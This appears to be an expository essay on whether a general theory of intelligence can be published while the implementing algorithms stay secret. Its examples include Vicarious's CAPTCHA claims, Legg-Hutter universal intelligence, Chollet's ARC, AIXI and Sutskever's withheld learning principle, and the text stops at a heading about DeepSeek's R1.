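# Publishing a general theory of intelligence while keeping the implementation secret

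## The question and where it came from

A general theory of intelligence is a set of claims about what intelligence is, how it arises or how to measure it, meant to hold for many systems, including brains and computer programs. An implementation is the algorithms, code, data and settings that make one system work. Whether a company or a researcher can publish the theory and keep the implementation secret is partly a scientific question, since other people have to be able to test a theory, and partly a question of law and public policy.

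Most current AI systems are built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, usually by running the model on examples and correcting its errors. The trained weights are part of the implementation, and most implementations also contain a core method that gives the developer its main advantage, such as a training algorithm or an architecture, which is the plan of how the model's parts connect. Developers often hold the core method as a trade secret, meaning information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

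A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, once argued that a real advance in AI must involve a scientific theory of intelligence, and that a developer can publish the theory without the proprietary algorithms. On this view, wanting to protect the algorithms is no excuse for withholding the theory. The commenter made an exception for anyone who thinks that one algorithm explains all intelligence, since for that person the algorithm is the theory and there is nothing separate to publish. The commenter wanted such people to have to justify their secrecy to "a Senate subcommittee", probably because a single algorithm behind all intelligence would matter too much to the public for its owner alone to decide who sees it.

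A sceptic could reject the argument's premise. Engineers sometimes build things that work before anyone can explain why, and a developer in that position would have an algorithm to hide but no theory to publish. The commenter could answer that such a system is not a "real" advance, but that would make the premise true only by definition.

The comment does not name a company. Hacker News numbers its posts in order, and dated posts by another user, pfedor (2013), place the comment between 4 October and 4 November 2013. During those weeks Vicarious, a San Francisco start-up, announced what it presented as a step towards human-like AI and declined to explain how the system worked. The overlap does not prove that the commenter had Vicarious in mind, but the case fits the argument closely. Because the company later published its method, we can also compare what outsiders could tell before and after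 publication.

### Vicarious and the CAPTCHA claim

D. Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded Vicarious in 2010 to write software based on what they called the computational principles of the brain. George had previously founded Numenta, a company with similar aims, with Jeff Hawkins and Donna Dubinsky, and had been its chief technology officer. Vicarious raised $15 million in 2012. In a discussion of the funding on the forum LessWrong, titled *Strong AI startup raises $15M*, one reader could find no reference to the company's "recursive cortical networks" outside its own press release, and asked whether a patent was pending "or why the secrecy?"

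On 28 October 2013, Vicarious (2013) claimed in a press release that it had achieved success rates of "up to 90%" on CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to tell human visitors from automated programs. At the time, it usually asked the visitor to type out a string of warped and crowded letters. Researchers at Stanford had suggested calling a CAPTCHA scheme broken once a program solves 1% of its puzzles, since a program that fails can try again.

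In the press release, George also made a claim about theory, saying that solving CAPTCHAs in a general way "required us to understand how the brain does it". The company supported both this claim and the one about performance with a short video. It published no paper, and according to The Kurzweil Library's *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA 'Turing test'* (2013), it did not plan to release the network or its algorithms. Readers therefore could not find out what the founders claimed to have understood about how brains see.

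Specialists were polite but could not fully assess the software. Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI* reported that Luis von Ahn, a co-inventor of the CAPTCHA, had by then heard as many as 50 claims to have beaten it. Nils Nilsson, a historian of AI at Stanford who had supervised George's doctorate, thought it was probably a good advance but "would need to know more". Phoenix and George said that their software learned from just ten examples of each letter. In Popular Science's *Software Learns To Crack CAPTCHAs*, Chris Eliasmith, who builds brain models at the University of Waterloo, pointed out that this claim depended on whether ten examples were enough for every font or whether each new font needed more. Neither Eliasmith nor von Ahn could say whether the software was more brain-like than other machine learning.

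After John Bohannon of the journal *Science* called the claim "unsubstantiated" in an e-mail to the company, the founders offered him a demonstration over Skype. According to his account, quoted in io9's *Tech company claims “major breakthrough” in developing AI*, the software solved a PayPal CAPTCHA at once, then failed on one with Cyrillic characters and another with a chessboard background. Phoenix explained that the company had not trained the software on other languages. Three puzzles are far too few to estimate a success rate, and no number of puzzles could have shown whether it worked like a cortex.

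The founders gave two reasons for not publishing. George called papers "very constraining", because they tie researchers to one-year projects when the company wanted to make longer bets. The World Economic Forum's *How artificial intelligence is getting even smarter* (2015), an interview with the company, includes the same complaint about academic life, where researchers are under pressure to publish within about nine months of a grant. Phoenix said they did not want to give spammers ideas. Neither is a reason to withhold a theory, because a statement of principles about vision would have helped spammers very little and need not have taken a year to write.

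The sharpest criticism came from Yann LeCun, then director of New York University's Center for Data Science and a leading figure in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples. A reader copied LeCun's post and George's reply into a mailing-list thread, *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA ‘Turing test’* (2013). LeCun called the announcement "a textbook example of AI hype". He wrote that breaking CAPTCHAs mainly interested spammers and security researchers, that recognising objects in photographs was much harder, and that a system from twenty years earlier could already read a string of characters while separating them from one another. His main complaint was that a company that chooses its own test data runs no risk of being beaten, so he thought journalists should ignore start-ups that do not report results on widely accepted benchmarks, the shared tests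 researchers use to compare their systems.

George replied that the system passed 90% of a set of 10,000 CAPTCHAs downloaded from Google's reCAPTCHA service, and posted a link to the set. He added that the characters in LeCun's old demonstration were easy to separate, and that results on standard benchmarks would follow. Other people could use the link to run their own programs on the same puzzles, but they could not confirm the 90% because they had neither George's program nor its answers.

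Vicarious could have met LeCun's complaint about benchmarks by submitting the system's answers to a public test while keeping its code private. The Hacker News commenter wanted an account of what intelligence is, which good benchmark scores would not have supplied. In 2013 Vicarious offered neither benchmark results nor such an account. Popular Science's *CAPTCHA is Dead, But the AI Winter Lives On* reported that the company warned in its question-and-answer sheet for the press that further news would be a few years away.

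### What the 2017 paper added

Four years later, on 26 October 2017, *Science* published a paper by George and colleagues that described the recursive cortical network in full, and Vicarious put a reference version of the code and its datasets online.

The network is a generative model, which means that it represents how an image is produced and recognises things by working backwards from the image to its most likely causes. One part of the model covers an object's outline and the other covers the look of its surface. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference*, a 2025 paper that builds on the network, describes the outline part as alternating layers of features, such as fragments of contour, and pools, each of which lets a feature shift, stretch or turn a little. Sideways connections between the pools make neighbouring fragments move compatibly,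 so a letter A can bend a long way without its strokes separating. To read a CAPTCHA, the program passes messages up, down and across these layers until it settles on the set of letters that best explains the picture. It separates and identifies the letters in the same process, which helps when they overlap.

Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017), the post that accompanied the paper, gave success rates for a single model: 66.6% on reCAPTCHA, 64.4% on BotDetect, 57.4% on Yahoo and 57.1% on PayPal. People manage 87.4% on reCAPTCHA, according to Inside Science's *Robots Break Popular ‘I Am Not a Robot’ Tests* (2017). The network also outperformed deep neural networks on a standard test of reading text in photographs while using 300 times less training data, according to the abstract reproduced in George's *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*.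 LeCun had asked for this kind of comparison on a shared benchmark.

The "up to 90%" reported in 2013 and the 66.6% reported in 2017 measure different things, so the drop does not by itself show that the system had got worse or that the first number was false. The 2017 figure is for one model working across several styles of CAPTCHA, and in the same post Vicarious reported up to 90% for a model optimised for a single style. The 2013 figure may well have come from models tuned in that way, though the press release did not mention tuning, and "up to" could cover almost any lower rate. The founders also made a firmer claim, reported by Popular Science, that the software solved CAPTCHAs 90% of the time on average.

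It was also unclear whether Vicarious was reporting accuracy per character or per CAPTCHA. The chart it released in 2013 showed accuracy per character, as The Kurzweil Library's caption noted, but a visitor has to get the whole string right. If a program reads each character correctly with probability *p* and its errors are independent, it solves a puzzle of *n* characters with probability *pⁿ*. At 90% per character, it would solve only about 43% of eight-character CAPTCHAs (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). To solve 90% of them, it would have to read nearly 99% of characters correctly. George's "pass rate" on the 10,000 puzzles seems to refer to whole CAPTCHAs, but one line in a methods section would have removed the doubt.

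Meanwhile, a rival approach with a published method had achieved higher accuracy. In a 2014 conference paper, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues described a deep neural network that read house numbers in street photographs. *New Cognitive Deep-Learning CAPTCHA*, in its survey of earlier work, credits Goodfellow's group with solving reCAPTCHA 99.8% of the time. The Vicarious network therefore stood out for needing little training data and for resembling the cortex. The company had released only a success rate in 2013, which could not show either quality.

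### The separability claim

The 2017 post shows roughly where a line between theory and implementation might have run. Vicarious distinguished the "what" and the "how", which were in the paper, from the "why". The post drew from neuroscience four properties that a model on the way to general intelligence should have. It should be compositional, able to build new scenes from parts learned separately, and factorized, treating outline and surface, or object and background, as distinct. It should also be hierarchical and flexibly queryable, so that one model can name an object, trace its edges or fill in a hidden part without retraining for each task. Researchers at the company later set out such principles at more length in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, with the CAPTCHA network as their worked example.

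Vicarious could probably have published those four properties in 2013 without helping its competitors much. A competitor who read them would still have had to invent the layers, the sideways connections and the order in which messages pass. But publishing them would not have satisfied the critics. Much of the neuroscience behind the properties was already in print. The reason to believe that they matter for building intelligent machines was that a system with these properties worked, and outsiders could not examine that system.

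It is also unclear which side of the commenter's exception Vicarious fell on. Phoenix told Scientific American that the cortex was a single repeated circuit and that the company had built its software the same way. If intelligence comes down to one circuit, then describing it properly gives away the core method. Jeff Hawkins, George's former partner, held a similar view. In the mailing-list thread about the announcement, he wrote that in the end "there aren't multiple ways" of building intelligent machines, and listed the ingredients that they would need. Believing in one algorithm does not by itself commit anyone to hiding it, though, since Numenta's software was open source and Hawkins took the belief as a reason for patience, expecting a correct approach to win in time.

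The commenter's central idea, setting the exception aside, is the separability claim, which holds that a developer can publish a useful general theory of intelligence without revealing anyone's core method. The word "useful" matters because a vague theory is always safe to publish. For example, "the brain predicts its inputs" reveals nobody's algorithm, but it also gives other scientists very little to test or build on. Whether the claim is true depends on how much detail a theory needs to be useful, and on whether that much detail would point competitors to the method.

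Even if it is true, outsiders may be unable to check the theory when the best evidence for it is the behaviour of a system they cannot inspect, as they found in 2013. A developer who has published a sound, testable theory may also face demands to release the implementation, on the ground that basic science or public safety depends on it. The commenter said only that the owner of an algorithm that explained all intelligence would have to give the senators reasons for keeping it secret, not that the owner would have to release it.

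## What a general theory of intelligence fixes and what it leaves open

The separability claim depends on the fact that one description can fit many different machines. If thousands of quite different systems fit a developer's account of intelligence, competitors learn very little about the developer's own system from the published account, but if only one system fits, publishing the account reveals that system. Most theories of intelligence fall somewhere between these extremes.

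### Levels of description

The usual way to sort such accounts comes from the British neuroscientist David Marr. In his posthumous book *Vision* (1982), Marr argued that understanding an information-processing system means describing it at three levels. The computational level describes what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents information and what steps it takes. The hardware level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

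Marr's example was a cash register. It computes a sum, and addition suits the job partly because a customer should pay the same no matter what order the goods come in. The register can represent numbers in decimal or binary, so more than one algorithm would work. A child adding with a pencil from right to left may follow the same algorithm as the register on different hardware. Different mechanisms can thus satisfy the same description, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Hilary Putnam made the idea famous in the 1960s by arguing that octopuses and people could both feel pain despite having very different nervous systems.

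Sorting a list of numbers shows which level is worth keeping secret. At the computational level, the task is to return the same numbers in ascending order, a description that can be published without loss. Bubble sort, which repeatedly runs through the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, needs about 500 billion comparisons for a million numbers (roughly n²/2). Merge sort, which sorts small pieces and then combines them, needs about 20 million (roughly n log₂ n). If merge sort were a trade secret, its owner could explain to everyone what sorting is and still be the only one able to do it quickly. Similarly, most AI developers buy chips from the same few suppliers, so a core method usually belongs to Marr's algorithmic level.

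The levels still constrain one another. If the published theory of sorting also stated that 20 million comparisons are enough to sort a million numbers, it would rule out bubble sort but still allow merge sort and some of its relatives. Each further requirement shortens the list of algorithms that satisfy the theory, so theories of intelligence can be roughly ranked by how much they narrow the choice of algorithm.

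### Definitions and measures

The theories that leave the most open define intelligence without describing how any system achieves it. In *A Theory of Intelligences* (2024), Michael Hochberg, who works on evolution and ecology, proposed general equations meant to cover physical systems, living things and AI. He divided intelligence into solving, which reduces uncertainty about the immediate step, and planning, which breaks a complex goal into a sequence of subgoals. He kept to large-scale features because he saw no single objective way to express finer ones, such as reasoning and abstraction, mathematically. He also observed that researchers have no agreed theory of the process behind intelligence, in organisms or in machines. A theory this far from any mechanism is very safe to publish, but Hochberg conceded that others could not yet readily test his framework.

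In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists who both later worked at Google DeepMind, gave a more exact definition. They started from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent guesses how many heads will come up and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, so whoever designs the environment also sets the goal.

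The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, which for the purposes of the formula is just a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
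- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but has low complexity, because a very short program can print it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for most.
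- Υ(π) (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The weights express Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. Legg and Hutter pointed out that ordinary intelligence tests rely on it too. Someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is marked correct, although a polynomial that gives 58 as the next number also fits the first four.

Agents with different programs, or even different behaviour, can get the same score. Suppose there are only two environments, with K = 3 and K = 5, so their weights are 2^(−3) = 0.125 and 2^(−5) = 0.03125. An agent with expected rewards of 0.8 in the first and 0.5 in the second scores 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.03125 × 0.5 = 0.115625, whatever its code. An agent with expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 behaves differently but scores 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.1, which is also 0.115625. A competitor who knew only the score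 could not work out how the agent behaves, let alone what program it runs.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left the implementation open. They wrote that their definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent", and it would apply to a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. The definition still has consequences that people can dispute. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would score very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, since it could pick up simple regularities in almost any environment.

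No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out Υ exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore approximates it to build a practical test. The value of K also depends on the computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter showed that changing the computer shifts K by at most a constant, which they expected to be small for reasonable computers, but even a small constant can change which agent scores higher. If another computer swapped the two complexities in the toy case, the score of the agent with rewards of 0.8 and 0.5 would drop to 0.0875, and an agent with rewards of 0.5 and 0.8 would overtake it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis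 for the weights. People can debate all of this in public, because none of it depends on how any particular company's system works.

The AI researcher François Chollet disagreed with Legg and Hutter about measuring all intelligence on one universal scale. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that a measure needs a definite range of tasks, and that for now the only range we can assess properly is the one that matters to humans. He also thought that high skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill at nearly any task with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Schematically, each task contributes

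skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Generalization difficulty measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far a good solution differs from what the system could get from its built-in knowledge and the simplest program that did perfectly in training. Priors measure how much of the solution the system had at the start, and experience measures how much relevant new information it received on the way. The full formula also weights each task by its value and averages over all tasks in the range. For example, two systems might both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. Both start with priors of 0.1, but the first needs 0.2 units of experience and the second needs 0.5. The first scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 and the second scores 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1.

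An evaluator can estimate an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure from its behaviour alone. To apply Chollet's formula, the evaluator also has to know what the system started with and what data it learned from, and commercial developers usually keep both secret. Anyone can publish Chollet's definition without revealing a method, but applying it exactly to a closed system would require the developer to disclose part of the implementation.

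Chollet accepted that fully measuring prior knowledge would be impractical, so he proposed a test that assumes only knowledge people seem to be born with, such as a sense of objects and of small numbers. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees about three worked examples, infers the rule and draws the answer to a new case. Chollet kept some of the puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The newest version, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts the solver into an unfamiliar game without instructions and measures how efficiently it acts compared with people.

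An outsider can count a closed system's actions in a game, but the count leaves out whatever the system practised on beforehand. This mattered in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. The test's organisers credited better reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic had developed the model after the format became public and had not explained the gain. The model improved much less over its predecessor on a private set of similar games, which would fit targeted practice but doesn't show what the model was trained on. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much of the gain came from efficient learning and how much from relevant practice, a distinction that Chollet's definition depends on.

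Very different systems can also get similar scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems that attempt the puzzles, reports that some with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by more than a factor of a thousand. Opus 5, whose method is secret, scored 90.4% on the older ARC-AGI-2. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen's entry for the Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian non-profit, scored 91.25% without internet access in the ARC-AGI-2 competition. Chen's team has published its method and code, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The two systems may have faced different sets of puzzles, but nobody could have worked out from the scores alone which design produced which.

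A measure can still give competitors a target. Chollet suggested that developers could use a computable approximation of his formula as the objective when building an intelligent system. In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor had reached 100% by December with a special test set-up. AI was improving quickly in general during those months, so it is hard to say how much the published test contributed.

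Chollet's definition also favours a particular design, in which an intelligent system writes programs that have skill but no intelligence of their own. Chollet noted that this should encourage interest in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to solve tasks. His theory therefore narrows the choice of method a little more than Legg and Hutter's does, but it still allows a great many.

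### A complete theory that no computer can run

Universal intelligence has a maximum, and the agent that reaches it is AIXI, which Hutter had already set out in a series of papers and a 2005 book. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

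The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each q is a program that might be the true environment, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and U is the computer that runs it. The last sum includes only programs that would produce both everything the agent has seen so far and the possible future being considered, and it gives shorter programs more weight. The square brackets contain the total reward from the present step k to the end of the agent's life at step m. The alternating maximums and sums cover the steps ahead, with a maximum over the agent's actions and a weighted average over the environment's possible responses at each step. The action aₖ is the one with the highest expected total reward.

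Suppose that after a few steps only two programs still fit AIXI's observations, one 3 bits long and one 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI treats the first as 80% likely and the second as 20% likely. Its only remaining choice is between left and right. Going left earns 0.5 if the first program is true and nothing if the second is, which averages 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Going right earns 0.2 if the first is true and 1 if the second is, which averages 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. AIXI therefore goes left. If it then sees something the first program could not have produced, it drops that program and would go right if it faced the same choice again.

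Once U, m and the possible actions and perceptions are chosen, the equation determines everything AIXI does. But it does not lead directly to an implementation, because no computer can finish the calculation. AIXI would have to consider every program that might describe the world, and no general procedure can tell which of them fit. Even without that problem, looking ahead takes a lot of computation. With two possible actions and two possible perceptions at each step, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, different futures over 20 steps. Hutter called AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

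People have built quite different things from this one published line. Hutter defined a version with limits on time and program length that was still far too slow to run. Researchers approximated AIXI by brute force for tiny repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Another approach picked candidate programs at random, with shorter ones more likely. Joel Veness and colleagues combined a method from data compression with a search technique that had done well in computer Go. Their agent learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules. If a company had developed this combination and wanted to keep it secret, the publication of AIXI would not have revealed it.

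AIXI fits the separability claim best of all the theories here, but its usefulness depends on what a reader wants from it. Hutter called AIXI a gold standard for practical agents, and mathematicians can prove, for example, that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But a neuroscientist who wants to know how a brain copes with limited time and energy learns little from an agent that has no such limits. Hutter answered that human intelligence is probably messy and that ideal rational behaviour captures the essence of intelligence. Readers who think intelligence is essentially the ability to cope with limits will find the theory much less useful.

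### Laws, principles and algorithms

Empirical laws describe regularities in systems that people have already built, so each law applies to one family of systems and leaves open the choices within it. The best known are scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance improves with size, data and computing power. Empirical laws fix much less about behaviour than AIXI does, but they describe machines that exist.

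Learning principles go further and specify something a system must contain or a rule by which it learns. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads the research company Safe Superintelligence, discussed one example, the value function, in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores for its attempts, but it may take thousands of steps before it gets any score. A value function estimates along the way how well the attempt is going, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, so the model can correct itself before the attempt ends.

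That principle is public and competitors can use it freely, but it leaves much undecided, including what data should train the value function and how far to trust its estimates. Experts also disagree on how promising it is. Patel mentioned that a paper on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, suggested that it may be hard to learn the value of a half-finished attempt. Sutskever called that a lack of faith in deep learning and expected value functions to be useful, although he thought they would only speed up what models can already learn without them.

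Publishing a full algorithm leaves the least open. Vicarious' 2017 paper described the recursive cortical network in enough detail for a competent reader to rebuild it, leaving mainly the choice of programming language, computer and settings. The paper also offered a theory of how vision works, but it could not have explained that theory in the same detail without also disclosing the method.

### When the theory is the method

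Later in the interview, Sutskever touched on a theory that he would not publish. He argued that people learn much better than current models do. A teenager, for example, can drive after about ten hours of practice. Evolution may have prepared us for seeing and moving, he said, but it can hardly have prepared us for mathematics or programming, which are recent and which people also learn reliably. He inferred that people have better machine learning. One possible obstacle to copying it is that neurons may do more computing than we think. Even so, he said, the human case points to "some machine learning principle that I have opinions on", but circumstances made it hard to discuss in detail. When Patel had asked how to change the way we train models, he had replied that "we live in a world where not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

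Sutskever published an argument that some principle explains how learning arises in brains and in machines, but he withheld the principle itself, which looks like a general theory of intelligence. His case doesn't fit the Hacker News commenter's view well, because the commenter made an exception only for a single algorithm behind all intelligence. Sutskever's principle could be a core method without explaining everything, as long as it was short and competitors knew how to use it.

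In deep learning, stating a principle precisely can be almost the same as writing the code. In 2015, researchers at Microsoft reported that very deep neural networks train much better if each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of passing on the output alone. In code, this means writing y = x + f(x) instead of y = f(x). The researchers published the method and it became widely used, but a company that wanted to keep the implementation secret would have had to keep the principle secret too.

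At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that many of the industry's algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He was asking the US government to help protect companies from Chinese industrial espionage, so he had a reason to stress the secrets' value, and the figure is presumably a round one. He also did not claim that the secrets are theories, and a few lines of code might make training cheaper without teaching anyone anything about intelligence. If he was right, though, a core method can be very short, and a developer cannot assume that a short statement is harmless.

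In a 1977 paper, Marr distinguished problems that have a theory independent of any method from problems that many processes solve together, where the simplest description is of how those processes interact. He suggested protein folding as a possible example of the second kind. If learning in brains and machines is also of that kind, a developer cannot explain in general how it works without describing the method, because no shorter description exists.

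Publishing a principle gives away little if a developer still needs a lot of engineering to make it work, but how much engineering a principle needs evidently varies from case to case. Hutter had published the complete AIXI equation by 2005, and Veness and colleagues reported their game-playing agent in 2011, after adding two substantial ideas that the equation does not contain. By contrast, other researchers could try the one-line change of 2015 almost at once. A developer who has the principle is in a better position than anyone outside to judge how much engineering it needs.

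Sutskever described two bottlenecks in research: having ideas, and having the computing power and engineering to realize them. In the 1990s, he said, people had good ideas but could not demonstrate them convincingly on the computers of the day. Now computing power is plentiful, and testing an idea often takes little of it. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models, and none of its experiments used more than 64 processors. Sutskever estimated that these were equivalent to about two of today's. If he is right, many competitors could test a published principle immediately.

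Patel argued that the transformer became the standard because people confirmed it with larger and larger amounts of computing power, and that a laboratory with fifty ideas needs some way to find the one that matters. He cited estimates that companies like OpenAI spend $5–6 billion a year on experiments, while Sutskever's company had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever answered that his company had enough to prove its ideas, since the others spread their spending over products and many lines of work. If he is right, his company's advantage lies mainly in its ideas, and publishing them would give that advantage to competitors with more computing power. A company whose advantage lies in its engineering would lose much less by publishing the same principle. So the reply about engineering is probably right for some developers but wrong for Sutskever.

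Critics of the interview complained that Sutskever declined to answer exactly where listeners needed an explanation, while his company tells the public that superintelligence is within reach. Some suspected that he had no ideas beyond those of other laboratories and that secrecy hid this. Outsiders cannot tell a secret theory from no theory, because a refusal to explain is likely in either case. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that Sutskever has a sound principle, and that he would decline to explain it 90% of the time if he had one and give a similar answer 60% of the time if he didn't. Hearing him decline should then raise the listener's estimate only to about 39%. These numbers are invented, but no realistic ones would make the refusal strong evidence.

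In Sutskever's defence, nobody has to trust him to assess his argument that a principle exists, since anybody can compare how people and models learn. He claimed only to have "opinions" about the principle. He also did some of what the critics asked for by talking in general terms about value functions and poor generalization. Like the four properties that Vicarious drew from neuroscience, these remarks are safe to publish, but they are too general to show whether he has anything more. He seemed to expect such doubts, because he said elsewhere in the interview that the way to communicate powerful AI is to show people the AI itself, and that an essay about it cannot compare. A working system could persuade people that he had found something without revealing the principle.

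The critics' objection does not refute the separability claim, which is about what publication reveals. But it bears on how much credit an unpublished theory deserves, which is hardly any. A developer who says a principle is too valuable to disclose may be telling the truth, but the claim gives others no more reason to believe the theory than they had before.

### When the separability claim holds

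How much a published theory reveals depends on how far it narrows a competitor's search. Suppose a competitor thinks 1,024 methods are equally likely to be behind a rival's system. Finding the right one takes 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the theory fits 512 of the methods, it reveals one bit, and the competitor still has most of the work to do. If it fits only four, it reveals eight bits, and the competitor can try all four. In general, a theory that fits a fraction *f* of the methods reveals log₂(1/*f*) bits.

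The count should include only methods that the competitor took seriously, because ruling out what everybody had already ruled out reveals nothing. The time and money needed to test each method also matter. Four candidates that each take a year and a billion dollars to test may protect a secret better than a thousand that a researcher can test in a week. A theory can also make one method obvious while formally allowing millions. The methods are then not equally likely, and the formula gives too low a figure.

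A theory can be precise and still be safe to publish. AIXI specifies an agent's behaviour in every detail without singling out a practical method, whereas the one-line change of 2015 reveals the method but almost nothing about what intelligent systems do. Safety depends on whether the theory is precise about what such systems achieve or about how they achieve it. This also weakens the Hacker News commenter's exception. Even if a single algorithm produces all intelligence, its owner could publish a definition of what the algorithm achieves, just as the owner of a secret sorting method could define sorting. The owner could not explain how intelligence arises without revealing the algorithm.

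The separability claim therefore holds for a theory under two conditions. The theory must describe intelligent systems in enough detail for others to test it or build on it. It must also allow implementations so numerous and expensive to try that knowing the theory brings a competitor hardly any closer to the core method. Definitions and measures usually meet the second condition easily, but a short principle that can be turned directly into code does not. Between these extremes, publishing a theory reveals less about the core method when the theory allows more implementations.

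## What a published theory gives away to competitors

Counting the methods that fit a theory measures only part of what its publication gives away. Even without code, a publication can show competitors that somebody has succeeded, and so that success is possible, as well as which direction to search in, how large the gain is and what does not work.

Knowing that something is possible matters most to a competitor whose early attempts fail. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that an approach can work, and that if it can, each attempt has a 25% chance of success. After four failures, the laboratory should think the approach has about a 7% chance of working and the next attempt about a 2% chance of success. It would probably give up. If a rival has shown that the approach works, the next attempt still has a 25% chance of success, and the laboratory should carry on.

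The best-known example is the atomic bomb. The destruction of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed every government that such a weapon was possible. Six days later the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It explained the physics and described in general terms how American factories had produced uranium-235 and plutonium, but left out the design of the bomb. Governments already knew a bomb could work, so they mostly learned from the report which ways of making these materials had succeeded.

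Soviet scientists soon had the Smyth Report in Russian. It is hard to say how much time it saved them, because they had started their own project during the war and had spies inside the American one. One spy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was largely a copy of that design. The report can't have mattered much for the design, which it did not contain. But a government can give a public report to every engineer on a project, and it would hesitate to share stolen documents that widely.

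### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

A more recent case involves an AI training method. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, reported many results but almost nothing about how to reproduce them.

One chart showed o1's accuracy on AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the US, rising with the computing power used in training. Another showed it rising with the computing power used to answer. The horizontal axes were logarithmic and had no amounts marked. On such an axis, a steady climb means that accuracy rises by a similar number of points each time computing power is multiplied by the same amount. If ten times as much computing power added 10 points, for example, a hundred times as much would add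 20. Readers could see that accuracy was still rising, but not how much computing power the gains took.

OpenAI also explained that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought. The model had learned to notice its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when stuck. The company published a few sample chains of thought from an early version of the model, but it decided to show users only a summary of each chain and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons.

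The two charts are closer to an empirical law than to a full theory of intelligence. But they do express a general idea that others could test, that a model reasons better with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, and OpenAI published it without the algorithm. Informed outsiders could work out a little more. ARC Prize inferred that OpenAI was generating many artificial chains of thought and training the model on them, but could not tell how the company chose which ones to use.

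### How DeepSeek built R1

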